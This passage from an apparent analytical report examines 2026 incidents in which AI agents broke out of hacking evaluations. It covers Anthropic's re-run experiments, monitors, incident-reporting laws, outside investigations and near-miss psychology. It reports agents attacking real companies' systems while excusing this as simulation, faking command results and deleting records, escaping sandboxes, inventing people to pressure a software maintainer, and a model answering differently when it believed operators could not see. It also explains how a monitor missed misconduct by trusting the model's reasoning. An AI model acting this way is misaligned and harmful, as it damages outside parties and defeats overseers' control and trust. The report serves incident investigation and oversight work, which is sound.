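To test the July explanation, Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop.

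The researchers tried this just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. When they added signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs either way. Only a blunt statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped the model from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of runs.

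That is strong evidence against the simple version of the July explanation. Mythos 5 acted differently when it was certain that it was on the real internet, but strongly suspecting it made little difference.

In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1 percent as real in its reasoning. But nobody had asked it that question then, and Anthropic had wrongly told it in its instructions that there was no internet, so some of the difference could be a reasonable response to false information.

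The model also acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In re-runs of the original transcript, it continued to access the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established left the rate almost unchanged. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining access involved reading data rather than altering it. A firm prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

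The re-runs also weakened the reassuring part of the July account, that the research model had stopped after recognizing a real company. When researchers restarted the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky. The model might still have stopped after more than ten actions, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

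All these experiments have limits. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model made up the computers' responses. The researchers also restarted each run partway through, so the model may have been continuing a course set by earlier actions. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between versions of a test more than any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal activity and found hints of unspoken doubt about the simulation, but called this evidence weak.

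An outside investigation is valuable because Anthropic was also testing its own models. By September it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and less extensive. It is based only on Anthropic's internal August risk report, so it can't serve as an independent check on the September diagnosis.

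### Earlier signs

Anthropic publishes system cards that describe its tests of its models and the problems found. It says earlier cards had described milder forms of both behaviors. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' login details. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

So Anthropic had recognized and documented both behaviors, but its pre-release testing had never checked for them under the conditions of the incidents, in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

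Mythos 5's training records contained a closer match to the incidents. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the setting was simulated. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Many of these tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. The model was right that the websites were fake, but the habit of excusing such behavior in simulations becomes dangerous when the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents and worked out most of this afterward.

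The company also passed up a possible remedy. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few early training tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The second left these tasks out and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than Anthropic had seen between similar training runs before. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made a model lazy.

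Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8. The experiment used a broader set of tasks than Anthropic had at the time, so keeping the original few would probably have helped less.

Anthropic had acted on other warnings. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says that in February the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for repair. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. The company acknowledged that its wider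 work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

Another warning came from across the industry in May 2026, when METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic was one of four companies that had contributed models and information, but it did not begin its large review of hacking transcripts until OpenAI's disclosure in July.

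### The changes of August 31

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations too. It built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to an interlock, because the run stops without anyone having to decide that the alert is serious, as on-call staff at OpenAI had to do on June 27.

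A monitor of this kind would have had plenty of time to work, since Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. When Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the incidents, the monitors reliably caught the behavior. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic built the monitors after it knew what had happened.

A different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the setting was simulated. A monitor that accepts a model's reasoning uncritically will repeat the model's mistakes. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the same monitor flagged about 50 percent.

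Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run hacking evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what is in and out of bounds as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of claiming that there is no access.
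- Monitor each run as it happens, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic's own experiments suggest that the written instructions are the weakest of these. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted targets just before one of its harmful actions, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. When they placed the same reminder three turns earlier, the model stopped 40 percent of the time. The whole run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. An instruction at the start might work better by keeping the model from going in the wrong direction, but the researchers did not test that.

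Checking beforehand that a task has a solution would also have missed two of the four incidents, because the research model's target shut down automatically partway through the run and the Opus 4.6 version broke its own target. A working way to quit might have helped more. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic did not list a quit command among the practices for its partners.

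The incidents also affected the company's overall view of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," mainly because of greater uncertainty.

### Incidents at the UK institute, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

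AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. Neither AISI nor Anthropic had a monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself, but AISI detected its incident within days, while Anthropic took months.

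Anthropic learned on July 24, the day before AISI's incident began, that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Neither Anthropic's July 30 post nor AISI's public summary mentions any warning between the two organizations during those days. A prompt warning could have given AISI a reason to cut off the internet access.

In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported unauthorized actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

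The disagreement affects how reassuring Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises are. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They could take such actions more or less often in a real system that they mistake for a simulation.

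Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

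## Reporting duties and outside investigation of AI incidents

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which largely chose what to disclose. California and the European Union already had laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the American chemical reporting rules, all three laws apply mainly to incidents that cause harm, so they cover few near misses. The United States has no AI counterpart to the Chemical Safety Board. Outside investigators have worked on terms agreed with the company they were investigating.

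### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun training, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

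The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
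- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 2026 incidents caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in property damage, so only the fourth definition could apply to them.

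OpenAI's incident is a borderline case. Its agents faked the results of some commands, and some tried to delete records of their actions. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion for tests of deception probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that the deception was aimed at an automatic scorer, and that small trials of a technique did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law does not define "materially." In practice, the company would be the first to judge whether its own incident counted.

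Anthropic's incidents fit SB 53's fourth definition less well, because it counts deception only if the model directs it at the developer, and Anthropic's models mostly harmed or deceived outsiders. The same is true of the agent at the UK AI Security Institute that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

The law covers models used only inside a company. Reports must state whether an incident involved internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI could not have avoided reporting just because it never meant to release its research model.

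The law gives companies 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, although the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. Counting from discovery is fairer to a company that learns of an incident late, as Anthropic did when it found its January incident in August, but a company that does not read its transcripts may never have anything to report. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they identify critical incidents, but the law does not specify how thoroughly they must look.

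A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own published frameworks. If OpenAI put its planned rules on escalating warnings into its framework, California could enforce them, even for events far below the law's reporting threshold. But the threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

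SB 53 gives new protection to employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, and the protected recipients do not include outside investigators such as METR. An employee who saw agents getting online in May might have found it hard to show that the danger was serious enough.

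The public will learn little from the reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through public records requests, and that the state may give legislators and the governor copies with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits company names. The summary might reveal a trend, but an engineer at another company would need to know how an agent got out of its sandbox to check for the same weakness.

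### New York and the European Union

New York's law copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same gaps, but it requires a report within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal determination. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, including those used only internally. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, gives the start date as January 1, 2027, so the law was not in force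 during the 2026 incidents.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident differently, by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay."

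A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cyberattacks related to a company's model count as cybersecurity breaches. Reports of serious incidents should also include data on related near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

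The attack on Hugging Face was a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption may cover the agents running on the research model, but OpenAI would have had a weaker argument for applying it to those running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The same distinction matters for Anthropic, whose incidents involved both released and unreleased models.

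The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| First report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
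| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million |
| Models never released | Covered | Covered | Generally exempt |
| Near misses | Some deception of the developer | Some deception of the developer | Only as background to a serious incident |
| 2026 incidents | OpenAI's borderline, Anthropic's unlikely | Law not yet in force | Depends partly on whether the model was released |

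Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework, called for in a June executive order, that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also asks companies to report incidents. Early access might help the government find a dangerous ability, but these incidents happened during the companies' own tests, some of which involved models that were not about to be released.

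### Six days at OpenAI

With no investigating agency, several public bodies began making inquiries separately. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee conducted the detailed outside investigation at OpenAI's invitation.

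The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, four more than planned. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI brought the team back twice. It ultimately provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, many overlapping with the first set. The extra days greatly improved the investigation, but OpenAI was not required to allow them.

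The investigators interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again under slightly different conditions.

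METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the transcripts. METR estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It also let the investigators quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. The company removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

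METR's investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging future invitations from companies influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this makes the report more credible, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about losing access.

A reader commenting on METR's summary of the investigation blamed OpenAI for these restrictions. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, and suggested that the law require this for sufficiently severe incidents. Congress modeled the Chemical Safety Board on that agency, and the law already gives the Chemical Safety Board much of what METR lacked, including the power to enter a site and issue subpoenas.

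### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, and in October it gave METR a broader role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members used company equipment and workspace.

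Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic, that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

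Redaction can keep important evidence from the public even when a company has no veto over an outside report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's reason was that the details were confidential and might help rival developers speed up their own work.

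Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable concern for a study of how a company does its research, because competitors could use the details. It would be a weaker reason for withholding who received an alert or why nobody stopped a run. A technical account of an escape might also contain trade secrets, but an investigator can usually describe a management failure without revealing any.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust METR, even though they cannot check the missing evidence.

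The arrangement also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review under the same redaction terms, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organizations publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

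Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluations and internal use. Its access is limited to an agreed scope, but it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week assignment to assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behavior such as deception and reward hacking.

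| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Four assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Three people, six days on site | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Data supplied on request, and interviews | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact any non-public information | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

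OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot program much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, which suggests the Accord commits companies to less than Altman had promised.

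Evaluators already inside a company could notice a problem before it becomes an incident, or start investigating within hours. But the Apollo and Transluce assignments cover agreed subjects, so neither gives the evaluators a standing right to investigate whatever goes wrong.

### What a full investigation would need

METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators would establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also find out how training produced the behavior and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

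METR says investigators of an AI incident need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations to give the public basic facts sooner.

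The six days at OpenAI were closer to such a first investigation. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern, the two questions that matter most for preventing a recurrence.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post, gives another reason to investigate. A harmful action alone does not prove that a model has bad aims, and researchers who have looked closely at alarming behavior have often found a harmless explanation. A first impression can also understate the problem, as when Anthropic at first blamed mainly its test setup.

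*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, such as its training; the context, such as a malicious instruction on a website; and the agent's errors of understanding or judgment. It recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. The Hugging Face attack had all three kinds of cause: training that had rewarded unapproved data sharing, tasks that could not be solved, and a mistaken belief about the scorer. A report that covered only the software flaw would have missed these causes.

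Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and identifies choices a government must make, such as who reports and to whom, whether reports are mandatory or anonymous, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report arrives. SB 53 settles most of these choices but includes very little about what happens after a report arrives. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the law does not require it to investigate or to warn other developers.

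### Catalogues and severity scales

The 44 cases of agent misbehavior in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also appear in its public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

The catalogue grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so a developer can compare an incident's level with the oversight it has in place. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught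 every case if companies had used it.

The numbers are a poor guide to which company has the most dangerous models. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may simply publish more. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to place cases within each level, although seven of the cases involved that model.

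The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a broader scale for loss of control, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental failure of control). An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment to real systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same worrying behavior. In August, IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at Level 2 because agents in each had acquired resources without authorization.

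Such a scale could help governments decide quickly which incidents deserve attention. However, it gives the same rating to an attack by about 700 cooperating agents and a few isolated runs on a wrongly connected network. IST considered the UK incident the most worrying of the three because the agent combined hacking with manipulating a person, but the rating does not reflect this. The institute also asked for standard disclosure forms and more information about the agents' instructions. Without those, two analysts could easily rate the same incident differently.

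### Objections to broader duties

Companies would have to spend more on investigations if they reported more incidents. METR's free use of models at OpenAI was worth more than three times what the Chemical Safety Board spent on its T2 laboratory tests, and it covered only part of the investigation METR recommends. This cost is a good reason to reserve full investigations for serious cases, but it hardly justifies skipping a short report, since SB 53 requires little more than the date, a plain description, and why the incident qualifies.

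Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed public report could help attackers reuse a flaw or competitors copy a training method. But the state can keep those details confidential and still pass on a useful warning, for example that agents have used a particular kind of package server to communicate. California and New York both protect the reports from public disclosure, and neither law requires the agency to promptly warn other developers.

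Reporting can also create legal risks for developers, because a written description of an intrusion may become evidence for the victim's lawyers or a prosecutor. Congress barred the use of the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but SB 53 has no similar protection for incident reports. A limited protection might encourage companies to report more frankly. But if it also covered the underlying transcripts, it could prevent people harmed by an agent from proving their case.

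The last objection is that agencies would receive too many trivial reports. In its evaluations for the Frontier Risk Report alone, METR found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating. At the rate of reckless or dishonest behavior that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training, a million episodes would produce about 250 reports, most about fake websites.

A duty based on specific events would avoid most of this. A law could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside organization's system without permission, even if it does no damage. Anthropic's first search found only six such runs among 141,006. The rule would also have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agents' message board in May or their takeover of OpenAI's own server in June. Covering those would require a second trigger, such as an agent getting past network isolation or gaining unauthorized administrator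 control.

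## Why the warnings were discounted

At five industrial sites and at OpenAI, people saw a sign of danger before the accident and kept working. At Anthropic, nobody looked at the evidence until months later.

| Case | Signal | Who saw it | How they classified it | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton | Eight overheated batches, 1991–1998 | Operators and several supervisors | Product quality problem | Kept producing, later in a larger kettle | Explosion; nine injured |
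| T2 | Three overheated batches among the first ten, 2004 | The owners | Problem with the recipe and cooling | Adjusted both and kept producing | Explosion in Batch 175; four killed |
| Bayer | Repeated bypassing of an interlock | Operators and some supervisors | Way around a weak heater | Left the heater and interlock as they were | Explosion; two killed |
| Louisville | Laboratory test of Product 034, 2012 | The company and its consultant | Hazard of one product | Enlarged the valves on two reactors | Another reactor burst in 2024; two killed |
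| Longview | Report rating the tank unfit for service, July 2025 | Managers | Known defect | Ordered more inspections and kept using the tank | Tank failed; 11 killed |
| OpenAI | Agents online in May, alert in June, server takeover in July | Three groups of staff | May: not disclosed; June: activity from a hacking test; July: security incident | Continued, then repaired the server and restarted | Break-in at Hugging Face |
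| Anthropic | Transcript of a model entering a real system, January | Nobody until August | Not classified | No decision | Three more incidents |

Staff at Morton, T2 and the Louisville company did not understand the warning signs they had seen. Morton's supervisors knew that batches ran hot but did not know that the dye could decompose. The Louisville company blamed one product for a hazard that came from the sugar in many of its products.

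In other cases, the people who better understood the risks had too little power to address them. Morton's researchers in England recognized that the reaction might run away, but they could only recommend tests to a plant in New Jersey. Two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that monitoring was inadequate but saw no new security measures afterward.

In Longview, the managers had both the warning and the authority to lower the liquid level.

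At Morton, T2, Bayer and OpenAI, people had also been through an earlier, similar event that ended without serious harm.

### How lucky escapes affect judgment

People often judge a decision by its result. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants gave similar ratings for success and a near miss, in which the manager had avoided failure by luck, and significantly different ratings for failure.

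In a second set of experiments, students ran a simulated vehicle day by day, using estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups data on failures and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

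Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found a similar effect on insurance decisions. About 100 people, some of them MBA students and others with a particular interest in risk, imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), one group learned nothing about past near misses, another learned of one the previous year, and the third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

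In one study, people who knew about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested decisions about evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened.

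A Morton supervisor who read that a hot batch had been finished could easily see it as a success. A note that the mixture had come within a few degrees of decomposing would have encouraged the supervisor to see it as a near accident, but to write that note, someone at the plant would have had to know the decomposition temperature.

These experiments used hypothetical choices, so they can't show how much past escapes influenced operators who had worked with a reactor for years. Dillon's *Close encounters* also cites some field evidence on false alarms, from a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for the storm to hit North Carolina. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Those residents had taken a precaution that proved unnecessary,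 whereas Morton's operators had gone without one and been lucky, and people may learn different lessons from the two experiences.

Leaders can also affect what staff notice. A study of NASA coauthored by business professor Peter Madsen found that people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, according to the engineering magazine Design World. The OpenAI executives who reportedly answered a warning by saying that tests had to move quickly were emphasizing speed over safety.

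### How much a safe record proves

Each harmless batch is some evidence that the risk is not extremely high, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose every batch has the same probability p of exploding, independent of the others. The probability of completing n batches without an explosion is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

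(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. T2's 174 completed batches therefore ruled out only a risk above about 1.7 percent per batch. At the company's rate of three batches a week, a 1.7 percent risk would mean a 93 percent chance of an explosion within a year.

Morton's 31 or 32 batches without an explosion were enough to rule out only a risk above about 9 percent per batch. The record of recoveries was even weaker evidence of safety. Operators regained control of all eight overheated batches, but even if each had a 31 percent chance of exploding, there was a 5 percent chance that none would.

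These are upper limits, and the true risks may have been much lower. Morton had made just six batches in its larger kettles, which ruled out only a risk above 39 percent (calculated exactly, since 3/n is too rough for so few batches). The limits also apply only if the batches were alike. At T2, mineral scale or worn parts could have made later batches riskier, so the early successes were poor evidence about Batch 175.

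AI developers can run far more trials than a chemical plant can, but a run is evidence of safety only if someone checks it. In July, Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who checked 10,000 independent runs would have a 65 percent chance of finding none. Real runs often share a fault, so they provide less evidence than independent runs would. In four of the six runs where Anthropic found break-ins, the target was the same company.

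### How departures become normal

Repeated escapes can also change what an organization considers acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how this happened at NASA in the years before a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, each time a seal came back damaged, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

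In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described a repeating cycle. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then NASA launched. In each review, they compared the latest damage with what they had accepted in the previous one, so the standard loosened in small steps and no one noticed how far it had moved. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

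Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules or taken a risk they understood to be deadly, according to a summary of the book by Psych Safety, a website about safety research. This differs from the popular explanation that managers under schedule pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In a later paper, *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that many parts of the shuttle had problems on every mission. Damage to the seals therefore did not stand out before the accident as it did afterward.

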